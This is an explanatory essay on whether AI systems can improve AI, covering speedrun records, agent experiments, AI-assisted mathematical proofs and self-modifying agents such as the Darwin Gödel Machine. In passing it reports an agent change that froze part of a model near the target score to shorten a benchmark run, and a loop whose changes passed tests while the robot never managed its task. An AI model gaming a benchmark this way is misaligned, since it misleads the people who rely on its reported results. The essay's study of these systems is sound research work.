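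Shallow changes can carry a field a long way, but only if somebody keeps producing deeper ones to borrow. A contestant set one record, a 30% gain, by switching to a new library for part of the model's calculations. This was a shallow change only because the library's programmers had already done the difficult work. Borrowed ideas also run out. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but about a third of the later ones were inventions. In a second study, from July 2026, METR estimated that each 1% of speed-up had cost about $200 of human labour until around the nineteenth record and about $2,500 after that. The estimates are rough, but their imprecision is unlikely to explain a twelvefold rise.

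A shallow change can also be hard to find. Two leading contestants told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". The contest is a narrow sample of AI research, since some tricks that help a small model don't help a large one. The contest also doesn't count the computing that Muon has saved elsewhere, so the 11% for deeper ideas probably understates their value.

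### What agents added to the speedrun

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR graded all four as shallow or moderate, and none as invented. But they looked much like other recent records, and four is too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. One of the agents noticed that the program had been ignoring one of its own settings, a bug that the human contestants had missed for months. (Fixing that counts as repair.)

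For its July study, METR let six models work alone, each with up to $10,000 to spend over five days. They started from a record of about 86 seconds set in March. Apparent gains by two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real improvement of about 1.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. By METR's estimate of what people cost, $10,000 of human work would have produced an improvement of about 4%.

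METR sums this up as an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. The horizon was about $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on how much human progress costs. If people can find a 1% improvement for $1,000, both horizons fall below $200. METR also thinks its set-up was wasteful, because experiments used 70–90% of the money in most runs. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the figures may already be too low.

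The volunteer who maintains the speedrun reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted roughly 70% of them, though he described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them different combinations of the same few settings. The maintainer's favourite change was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the chips, which it found by measuring where the time was going. He rejected two others as brittle. One of these froze part of the model once the error was very close to the target, which shortens the run but isn't a better way to train models. Nearly everything the agents found was what Henderson and Clark call incremental.

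### Klainerman's case that redesign will stay human

Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician at Princeton, has built an argument on the part of Lovelace's objection that survives Turing's reply. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), published in October, he accepts that machines will beat people at more and more tasks but doubts that they will redesign themselves. The argument runs as follows:

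1. Present AI systems get better at goals that people supply, such as predicting the next piece of text or writing faster code.
2. The great advances in science had no such goal. Klainerman asks what loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) could have led to calculus or quantum mechanics, and what gradient (the direction of small changes that reduce the error) leads from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's.
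3. Optimisation can produce unexpected abilities within a space that somebody has prescribed, but nobody has explained how it could produce a new framework of concepts. Those who predict an intelligence explosion owe us that explanation.
4. For the foreseeable future, then, people will have to make any major improvement in AI that requires new ideas or a fundamental change of design.

People largely supply the goals, as they did for the mother robot, AlphaEvolve and every contestant in the speedrun. There may now be exceptions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect OpenAI's unreleased model itself posed some of the questions it answered in October, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer when *Scientific American* asked about this, so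 the suspicion remains unconfirmed.

Even if calculus had no loss function, it does not follow that optimisation couldn't find it, because people often find new concepts while pursuing an old goal. Muon came out of a contest whose only aim was to finish sooner. Klainerman's own example of a great conceptual advance also began with an old question. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then worked out which equations such formulas can solve, and in doing so found a theory of symmetry that transformed algebra.

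The same example also supports part of Klainerman's view. A score that only counts settled questions would rate Abel's proof as highly as Galois's theory, at least on the question of the general formula. A search guided by that score would not favor the theory, even though it is fundamental to mathematics and mathematicians have essentially forgotten the proof. People could add a reward for brevity. Klainerman says that for his group's proof about black holes, which runs to well over 2,000 pages, no goal matters more than a shorter and more conceptual version. A program can count pages, but nobody knows how to score how conceptual a proof is.

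This difficulty is smaller for AI models, because existing measures can show whether a new design is better. For example, a search that tested the transformer fairly would have kept it for its efficiency, even though nobody had asked for a transformer. Klainerman's argument is therefore weaker for redesigning AI, the subject of his conclusion, than for mathematics. But a search can still get stuck at a local optimum, because a really new design often starts out worse than an old one that engineers have refined for years.

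Klainerman also compares self-improving AI with attempts to make a living cell. Scientists have tried for about seventy years to make self-replicating life from ordinary chemistry, and they have produced impressive components. In 2010 researchers made a bacterial cell run on a synthetic genome, and in 2026 researchers combined the copying of DNA with the production of membrane material. But nobody has got the components to sustain one another. Klainerman cites the chemist James Tour, who claims that researchers couldn't assemble a working cell even if they had every molecule and genetic sequence they wanted. Processes that work separately may interfere with each other, and in one experiment on membrane fats, adding another compound sharply reduced the yield. Klainerman thinks AI is in a similar position, because improving components under human direction is very different from a process that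 sustains its own improvement.

This is a fair warning against adding up separate successes, but it concerns self-sustaining improvement, and a machine could invent a new arm even if it couldn't keep improving on its own. AI companies also have an easier starting point than chemists with flasks of molecules, because they already have a working research process, with people in it, and can replace its parts one at a time. That is closer to the 2010 experiment, which succeeded because the synthetic genome went into an existing cell.

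Biology also shows that novelty can arise without a goal. Klainerman writes that natural selection generates genuine novelty, though it never had the goal of making an eye. It favored only what helped organisms survive and reproduce, as eyes did. But it had billions of years, so the example doesn't show how fast machines might do the same.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, made the opposite forecast at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians in July. According to Klainerman, Tsimerman expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and to produce new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls the forecast irresponsible. Some evidence has appeared since then, all of it from a field where computers can check the answers.

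In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the smooth flow of a fluid can break down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 agents found the solution under the direction of the company's mathematicians. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* explains that the proof settles two of the versions in the official statement of the problem. Klainerman discusses the version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. He finds it far more questionable than the one without a force, and thinks the solution teaches us little about real fluids.

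OpenAI published the proof both in prose and in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the two versions don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean version does contain a solution, but a different one from the one in the prose version. It is unclear how much of the approach was the machine's own, because two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of using their ideas, which the company denies.

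On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems OpenAI had tried at about 4,000, a success rate of roughly 9%. OpenAI claimed complete solutions to 63% of the 372, and 42% came with a full Lean proof. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a long search through cases might find, so most needed a general argument. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the cause was a sign error and that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts.

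The Riemann hypothesis is a better test of invention because an expert had said in advance what a proof would take. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that prime numbers are spread along the number line as evenly as they could be. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize such problems partly because they are fairly sure a proof needs either a new type of mathematics or a new link between unconnected areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes him and adds that he had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050.

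On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but people have to check that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The next day two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the proof and the statement, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the short version and found no errors, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports.

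The proof is very probably correct, but few people can say why it works. By the beginning of December nobody had documented a fundamental error, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. Mathematicians still lack a complete, reviewed proof that they can read. Rubinstein's 265-page account leaves several intermediate results unproved. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but doesn't derive one of the estimates it depends on. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not yet recognised the proof.

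Who invented it? Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov had used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. The method relies on a technique from calculus that has no direct counterpart for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge credits himself with replacing it by a series of linked transformations, and Claude with determining how many links the series needed. He also says that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end, and admits that he isn't yet expert in the parts it worked out. This is Turing's point about the ignorant teacher in an extreme form. Alpöge can't have ordered Claude, step by step, to do something he didn't understand. (His is the only detailed account of who did what, and his employer sells Claude.)

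Other mathematicians divide the credit differently. In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compares the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London calls the proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people had built. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, describes the proof as the moment when people realised that AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. This claim goes beyond the evidence, because a mathematician chose the problem and the line of attack.

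Under Boden's classification, the proof looks like combination and exploration on a very large scale. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists tools from several established branches of number theory, and Root.cz describes a surprising link between prime numbers and a family of curves. Tao's phrase "a new connection" describes this better than "a new type of mathematics", though that could change once more people understand the argument. Either way, a person and a machine together did something that leading experts thought would need a major new idea, and did it decades sooner than Tao had guessed.

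None of this refutes Klainerman's claim about goals, because Riemann set this goal 167 years ago. But the claim matters less if a machine pursuing other people's goals can help find methods that nobody had specified, as it evidently can. Tsimerman's forecast has been largely right about proofs. For conjectures, there is only a suspicion that OpenAI's model posed some of its own problems. Insightful definitions will take longest to judge, because a definition's value becomes clear when other people build on it, which they can hardly do before they understand it. The number theorist Dongryul Kim, quoted by 72news.ru, says that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture has simplified his own work, but he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof.

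### A matter of degree

The line between improvement and invention isn't sharp. METR used four grades for 77 changes to one program, and another judge might well have graded some of them higher or lower. Henderson and Clark's questions also have intermediate answers. The arm with a cable has the old motor and a new layout, but if the cable needs a tensioner that nobody has made before, one component also relies on a new idea.

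A search space can contain a new design that a machine would take too long to find. Klainerman points out that a computer could, in principle, go through every possible proof in a fixed formal system and eventually reach any proof that exists. A simple program could therefore have found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it would have been hopelessly slow. Alpöge and Claude found a way to reach it within a human lifetime. Finding a new elbow, a new arm or a new AI model also takes a practical way to search. These problems differ in how many things have to change together and how little the existing designs help in guessing which ones.

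A change of goal is harder to place on this scale. The warehouse needs its boxes moved, and lifting them is only one way to do that. An engineer who noticed that the boxes would slide down a sloping shelf on their own could do without the arm. A program that scored designs by boxes lifted per hour would give the shelf a zero because it lifts none.

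## When an improved system is also a better improver

Most improvements make a machine better at its task without making it better at making improvements. A sloping shelf may move boxes better than any mechanical arm, but it can't design the next shelf. Klainerman gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go extremely well by playing against itself. People had designed its learning method, which stayed the same throughout.

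Suppose a program designs arms for the warehouse, and a month's work on the present arm yields one that is 4% faster. Someone then changes the program, and a month's work on the same arm, with the same computing budget, yields one that is 6% faster. The program is now a better designer. If the program had made the change itself, or had built a better designer to replace it, the process would be recursive, because it would have improved its own ability to make improvements.

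The two kinds of gain are hardest to separate in software. An agent that gets better at writing code might also get better at rewriting its own code, so a higher score on a coding test could be evidence of both.

### Strict and loose definitions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who popularised the term recursive self-improvement (RSI), meant the stricter kind. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) explains that he meant a growing capacity to improve rather than better performance at a task. In 2007 he described a "seed AI" as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement", according to Digital Trends' *DeepSeek readies the next AI disruption with self-improving models*.

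Recent definitions are less strict. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic wrote in 2026 of AI systems that "design and refine themselves". This wording leaves open whether each version must be better at designing the next. Turing Post requires only that an AI system can design and develop its own successor. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a chain in which an AI system creates a better one, which creates an even better one.

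Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop in AI research in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. If AI speeds up AI research, the results make it possible to run more AI systems, and faster and more capable ones, which may speed up research further. They also count partial contributions to this loop, such as a model that produces better training data for the next one, and think this is plausibly happening already.

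The loosest use of the term covers almost any automatic search. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) applies it to an agent that changes how a model is trained, tests the model on a fixed benchmark and uses the result to choose the next change. AlphaEvolve would qualify if someone used it to search for training recipes, even if it never got better at finding them.

In 2015 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy described a scale of self-improvement. As Zhang, Yuan and Zhang summarise it, the scale begins with programs that alter their own code without improving, such as a virus that rewrites itself to escape detection. *Weak recursive self-improvement (RSI)* improves performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. *Strong RSI* improves the ability to improve. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang think that nearly all current systems are weak and that no deployed system has convincingly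 achieved strong RSI.

Working without humans is different from getting better at making improvements. A fully automatic program could repeat the same mediocre search forever, and a laboratory full of people could get steadily better at designing AI. Some people nevertheless make independence from humans part of the definition as well. A researcher named Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence, whereas people still decide which part of the code today's AI should improve.

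### What is the "self"?

Eryk Salvaggio asked in November 2026 what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to (*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). It could be a single program, a line of models, or a whole company with its staff and machines.

If the "self" in recursive self-improvement is a single program, that program has to change its own code or parameters. Much of the research described as recursive self-improvement doesn't fit this definition. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems this way. In 58% of them, the system changed part of itself, such as its parameters, its memory or the code around the model. In 28% it changed a component that it later used, and in 14% it improved something separate.

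If the "self" in self-improvement is a line of models, no single model has to change. Each version helps to train the next, much as von Neumann's machine builds offspring rather than rebuilding itself. But training another model isn't enough to continue the line. Conitzer asked an ordinary AI service to train as large a language model as it could, and it did so without further help. When he asked for improvements, it tried many and apparently made some progress. The small model was still far less capable than the one that had trained it, so the line would have ended there.

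*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* draws the boundary around the whole system of AI research and development, which may include human researchers. The paper also uses the term "closure", but in a different sense from the designers of the lunar factory. Here it means, roughly, how much of the research help that better AI could give gets through testing and deployment to the next round of research. This kind of closure can be high even if people do a lot of the work, as long as they test and adopt the machines' contributions efficiently.

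People with the same evidence can disagree about whether RSI has begun because they draw the system's boundary in different places. If the system is the whole company, a chip company whose computers help design faster computers has been improving itself for decades. Conitzer joined a working group that had to list the conditions for starting RSI, and the group soon found that it needed a clearer idea of what RSI meant. It was unclear whether RSI would include a process in which people still do some of the steps and AI only speeds up the whole, which Conitzer thinks is already happening. It was also unclear whether RSI would include one in which people only supply hardware or approve each change.

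Wherever the boundary lies, the system needs a way to tell which changes are improvements. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Mingguang Chen and colleagues, 2026) states, in a line Salvaggio quotes, that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment." A company can use its researchers' judgement, but a program on its own needs a substitute, and the most demanding one anybody has proposed is a mathematical proof.

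### The Gödel machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change would help. He called it a Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, and described it in *Goedel Machines*. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with a program for its ordinary task. It also has a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its surroundings, and the score it has to maximise.
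2. While the first program works, another part of the code, the *proof searcher*, goes through possible proofs.
3. The searcher looks for a proof that a particular rewrite, made now, would lead to a higher expected score than leaving the code alone and searching on.
4. If it finds one, the machine makes the change and continues with the new code.

The third step matters most because it requires a change to beat both the present code and the possibility that further searching would find a better rewrite. This let Schmidhuber prove that every change the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and the limits of what anyone can prove. An ordinary search can get stuck at a local optimum.

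The machine may also rewrite the proof searcher, so no outer layer has to stay fixed. Most learning systems do have a fixed outer layer. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that a robot can use meta-learning to learn how to learn new tasks faster, but the search that teaches it to do this does not change after its designers set it up.

Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, because a change to an AI system can almost never be proved useful, and a program that waited for proof would probably never change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a code-testing tool designed for one agent set-up may confuse the agent in another. To prove that a new tool will help, the machine would have to derive the model's behaviour on new problems from the billions of numbers that make up the model, and no one has axioms that would allow this.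 Even where a proof exists, finding it could take far too long, and Gödel's theorem implies that some true statements have no proof.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and their colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their Darwin Gödel Machine, published in May 2025, improves a coding agent that consists of a language model and a *harness*, the code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round has five steps:

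1. A program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few children have the best chance, but every agent has some.
2. The parent studies the records of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

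A child may join even if it scores below its parent. This helps the search escape local optima, because a feature that is useless at first may become useful once a later agent builds on it.

Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, the collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The agents gave themselves better editing tools, better ways to handle long texts and a form of peer review. These features also helped with other models and benchmarks, so the agents hadn't only adapted to one test.

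Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a version that people had checked to make sure every problem was solvable. OpenAI audited it in February 2026 and found that many of the problems models often failed had tests that reject correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the problems in training. These faults make it hard to say what a score of 50% means, but they don't easily explain the rise, because they affected the first agent as well as the last and both used the same model.

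As with the crawlers, luck could explain part of the rise, but not most of it. If the scores were typically off by 4 percentage points, the best of 80 equally good agents would appear to have gained about 10 points, whereas the measured rise was 30.

To test whether *self*-improvement mattered, Zhang and colleagues also ran the process with a fixed improver. The original agent wrote every change, and its descendants were only tested. This run did worse than the full version, so letting the improver change helped, at least over a whole run. Another run without the archive, in which each agent built on the one just before it, also did worse than the full version.

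Several parts of the system stayed fixed, most importantly the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote all the changes. On Polyglot, the agents were tested with OpenAI's o3-mini. A better harness lets a model use more of its ability, but it adds nothing to what the model learned in training, so the gains are limited. The researchers say that agents could in principle rewrite their own training code too, but left that out because training a model is expensive. The agents also couldn't change the benchmarks or the rules for choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two related systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, allow changes to the procedure for making changes.

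Zhang and colleagues argue that rewriting an agent is a coding task, so an agent with a higher coding score should also be better at improving itself. They call this a key assumption, and it is the weakest step in their argument for recursive self-improvement. Fixing a bug in someone else's program requires a clear idea of what the program should do, but improving an agent also requires a good guess about what limits its performance.

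### The best performer may be a poor parent

Later in 2025, Wenyi Wang and colleagues at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, examined that assumption and found that an agent's own score was an unreliable guide to how well its descendants would do. Suppose agent A solves 45% of the tasks and its descendants solve 44% to 46%, while agent B solves 35% but has descendants that reach 55%. A search that favours high scores will mostly explore A's descendants and may stop exploring B's before the best of them appear.

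Their Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore rates agents by how their descendants perform. Its name comes from the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a *clade*, an ancestor together with all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the program pools the results of everything descended from an agent into one measure, *clade-level metaproductivity*. The program then chooses which agent to develop by a partly random draw that favours clades with good results but gives new ones a chance, because little is yet known about them.

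Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a program with access to the true value of this measure could do everything a Gödel machine does. The true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so a real program has to estimate it from the ones it has already created and tested.

Even a perfect estimate wouldn't distinguish between two explanations for a successful family. B may be unusually good at rewriting agents, or its clumsy design may leave many easy improvements for anyone who works on it. The difference matters little for finding a good coding agent but a great deal for recursion, because B is a better improver only in the first case.

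### A loop that trains a model

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that changes how a model is trained, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine did not change the model. The system works on *post-training*, the rounds of training that follow once a model can predict text. The model was a version of Nvidia's Nemotron with 30 billion parameters, and the tasks were logic puzzles from a public competition.

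The campaign ran for four rounds over several weeks. In each round, eight identical agents began with the same working set of training code, data and settings, which people had prepared and checked. One agent ran it unchanged, to show how much scores varied by chance. The other seven each tried a different kind of change, launched training runs, fixed what broke and wrote up the results. Another agent then rewrote the search policy, a document listing what the next eight agents should try and avoid. No agent could overwrite the original training code or the rules that governed the policy.

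The researchers had first organized the agents more like a human research group, with one for data, one for training and one for evaluation. This failed because the agents built on each other's half-finished work, so accidental differences accumulated and the scores were no longer comparable. Eight agents that each did the whole job separately, from the same starting point, did better.

The final model scored 0.86 on the competition's public leaderboard, compared with 0.87 for the leading human entry, and ranked eighth of about 4,000. The test wasn't fully independent, because the agents used leaderboard results from earlier rounds to decide what to try next. The result is still strong evidence that agents can do much of the work of post-training. The same system also ran on models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but there was no human result to compare with.

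Shi and colleagues attach more importance to how the search policy changed along the way. The agents had been using an internal test as a stand-in for the leaderboard. They raised its overall score to 0.93–0.94, and on equations, the model's weakest type of puzzle, they raised accuracy from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. But the leaderboard score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. Under the next search policy, the agents were to look for changes that improved the leaderboard score even if they lowered the internal one.

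The researchers see this as discovery, because the loop had changed what counted as evidence. That is a fair description of the new policy, and many loops fail at this point. Chen, Zhu and Zheng mention a robotics study in which one change after another passed its tests while the robot never managed the task. But under the frozen rules, the leaderboard already took precedence and a gap between the two scores was a warning, so the agents were applying, with skill, a principle that people had given them.

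A search policy and a Nemotron model improved here. The agents that ran the search kept the same abilities throughout, and the improved Nemotron was never used as one of them, so only the policy could have become a better improver. But the policy also included the best training settings found so far, so later rounds would have gone better even if it had given the agents no useful guidance on how to search.

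### Five levels

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, posted on 10 September 2026 by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere, proposes a scale for such systems. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes the stages. In the first stage, an AI system carries out an improvement procedure that engineers designed. In the second, it chooses how to improve itself. In the later stages, it works out what information or experience it needs and adapts after release. In the fifth, it keeps refining the methods it uses to improve AI.

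An improvement counts only if it lasts beyond a single task and successors inherit it, so a chatbot that corrects its own answer isn't on the scale. The researchers give no dates, but they think the path is clearest in software engineering and harder in robotics and scientific discovery. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* notes that the paper hasn't yet been peer reviewed.

The Darwin Gödel Machine and A-Evolve-Training seem to have reached at least the second level, because agents in both chose which changes to make. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), which describes agents that write skills for robots, uses a five-level ordering of this kind to limit its own claims. Its agents choose strategies and gather experience, but the recursion applies only to the skills they write, and the paper leaves improving the agents themselves to future work.

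The scale mostly records which decisions people have handed over to the machine, not how well the machine makes them. A system at the fifth level could revise its methods every day and make them slightly worse each time. Chen, Zhu and Zheng likewise write that an improver that can be edited isn't necessarily more effective.

### Does generation ten improve systems faster than generation one?

A direct test would give the first improver and the tenth the same system to work on, with the same resources, and compare the results. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this a *swap test*. If *g*(*s*, *I*) is the average gain when improver *I* works on system *s* with a fixed budget, then generation ten is the better improver of that system if

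*g*(*s*, *I*₁₀) > *g*(*s*, *I*₁).

An ordinary run can't answer the question, because the system changes along with the improver. Suppose the first improver adds 8 points to the first system, and by the tenth round the tenth improver adds only 3 points to the tenth system:

| | Improver 1 | Improver 10 |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 8 points | not tried |
| System 10 | not tried | 3 points |

If progress has slowed by the tenth system, the improver may have got worse, or the system may simply have less left to improve. Researchers can check by running improver 10 on system 1. If it adds 12 points, and improver 1 added fewer, then improver 10 is the better improver even though progress has slowed. Accelerating progress is just as ambiguous, because an unchanged improver may have reached a system that is easier to improve. More runs of the same kind don't settle the question, because they never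 test the later improver on the earlier system or the earlier improver on the later system.

The Darwin Gödel Machine was run both with a fixed improver and with one that could change. After a few rounds, the two runs were working on different agents, so the comparison shows the value of letting the improver change over a whole run, not whether a late improver does better than an early one on the same agent. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* has a similar comparison. The average score was 73.7 when the agent could change which results it looked at before choosing its next experiment, and 66.4 when it always looked at the same ones. This doesn't compare an early improver with a late one on the same model either.

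Both improvers need the same budget. If generation ten gets twice the gain by running four times as many experiments, generation one might have done as well with that many. The final test also needs tasks that neither improver used to choose its changes. A test of A-Evolve-Training would need a different model as well, because its last search policy already contains good settings for the model it worked on.

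Few researchers have run such a test. Of the 90 RSI studies that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined, 26 claimed a better improver. Of those, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with equal budgets. In one of the four, MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points to a released system and the updated improver added 7.2 to an identical copy. STOP, another of the four, had mixed results. Hyperagents doesn't pass the strict version of the test because it moved the agent that does the tasks to the new setting together with the agent that improves it.

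MetaRSI is good evidence that a machine can help produce a better improver, in this case one that was better by almost half, but it covers only one update and one starting system. For the gains to compound, each new improver would have to raise the ability to improve by more than the last one did, and only a series of swap tests could show that. The longest series in the audit's list of comparisons tested improvers from rounds 0 to 4 on the same initial agent. The later ones did better, but the study didn't state that their budgets were equal.

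In the audit, an AI assistant did most of the first coding of the studies and overrated how independent their final tests were, though a separate coder checked the comparisons of improvers. The search covered only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or something close to it, and 106 of the 173 records date from September or October 2026. AI companies may have run better tests on their own models without publishing them.

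## How much of AI development AI systems now do

AI companies publish figures on how much of their own work AI does, and those figures rose quickly in 2026. Their claims describe different degrees of involvement. Anthropic says that Claude writes most of the company's code and leads about a quarter of its AI research, and OpenAI says that it has an automated research intern. Companies rarely publish tests of whether one generation of their models is better at improving AI than the last.

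In the experiment that tested whether darkened photographs help a model to recognise wet boxes, an AI system could take part in three ways:

- *Helping with a task*: a researcher plans the experiment and asks an agent to write the code that darkens the photographs. She reads the code, starts the runs and interprets the results.
- *Leading a task under supervision*: she asks the agent to find out whether darker photographs would solve the problem. The agent designs the experiment, runs it and writes up a conclusion, which she checks.
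- *Deciding what to work on*: the agent picks wet boxes out of hundreds of possible problems and commits a month of the company's compute to them.

How involved AI systems are in research doesn't determine how much they speed it up. An agent that only helps could save enough time for a company to make two years of progress in one, while an agent that chose every project might choose badly and slow everyone down. Researchers have to measure the pace separately, and METR published the most thorough attempt so far in November 2026.

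### Eight times as much code

Most published figures concern help with coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged (added to its shared programs) in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic made both counts itself.

Code per engineer had been flat for four years, then began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it. It climbed faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. Anthropic says its engineers direct and review code rather than type it, so Claude was assisting them with much of this work, though some of the code probably comes from longer jobs that Claude led. The company also warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because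 it measures quantity rather than quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried in July 2026 to work out what eight times as much code means for research. The conclusions are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with them. Kwa starts from the fact that researchers also read, think, plan experiments and talk to each other. Suppose that they used to spend half their time on code, and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas, if *M* is the growth in code output and *b* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, then

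researcher's speed-up = *M*ᵇ.

If *M* is 8 and *b* is one half, research output grows by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Eight times as much code is three doublings, but coding was only half of the job, so research output doubles one and a half times.

The estimated speed-up depends heavily on *b*. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable, and he says a more thorough analysis should vary it. The same formula gives a speed-up of 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70%.

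It matters much less how easily extra code can replace other work, which is the assumption that Kwa did vary:

| How well code replaces other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately, as in the simple model | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Very well | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor replacement, researchers soon have all the code they can use and turn to other things. They then produce eight times as much code in about a third of the time, so AI must have made coding far faster and freed most of their day. If code is a good replacement, researchers code nearly all day, and AI only has to make each hour about four times as productive. Researchers gain about the same in both cases. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the result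 fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

The weakest point of all these calculations is that they treat new code as equivalent to old code. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa's central figure from that trial is 1.83. If Anthropic's code has grown wordier by the same factor, the real increase is 4.4-fold, and the researcher's speed-up drops to about 2.

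People may also write code that hardly matters. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR generate a diagram of every dependency between a project's tasks, which nobody would have drawn by hand. People may also enjoy working with agents. The programmers in METR's trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though they had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff. Taking all this into account, Kwa estimates a speed-up factor of about 2.5.

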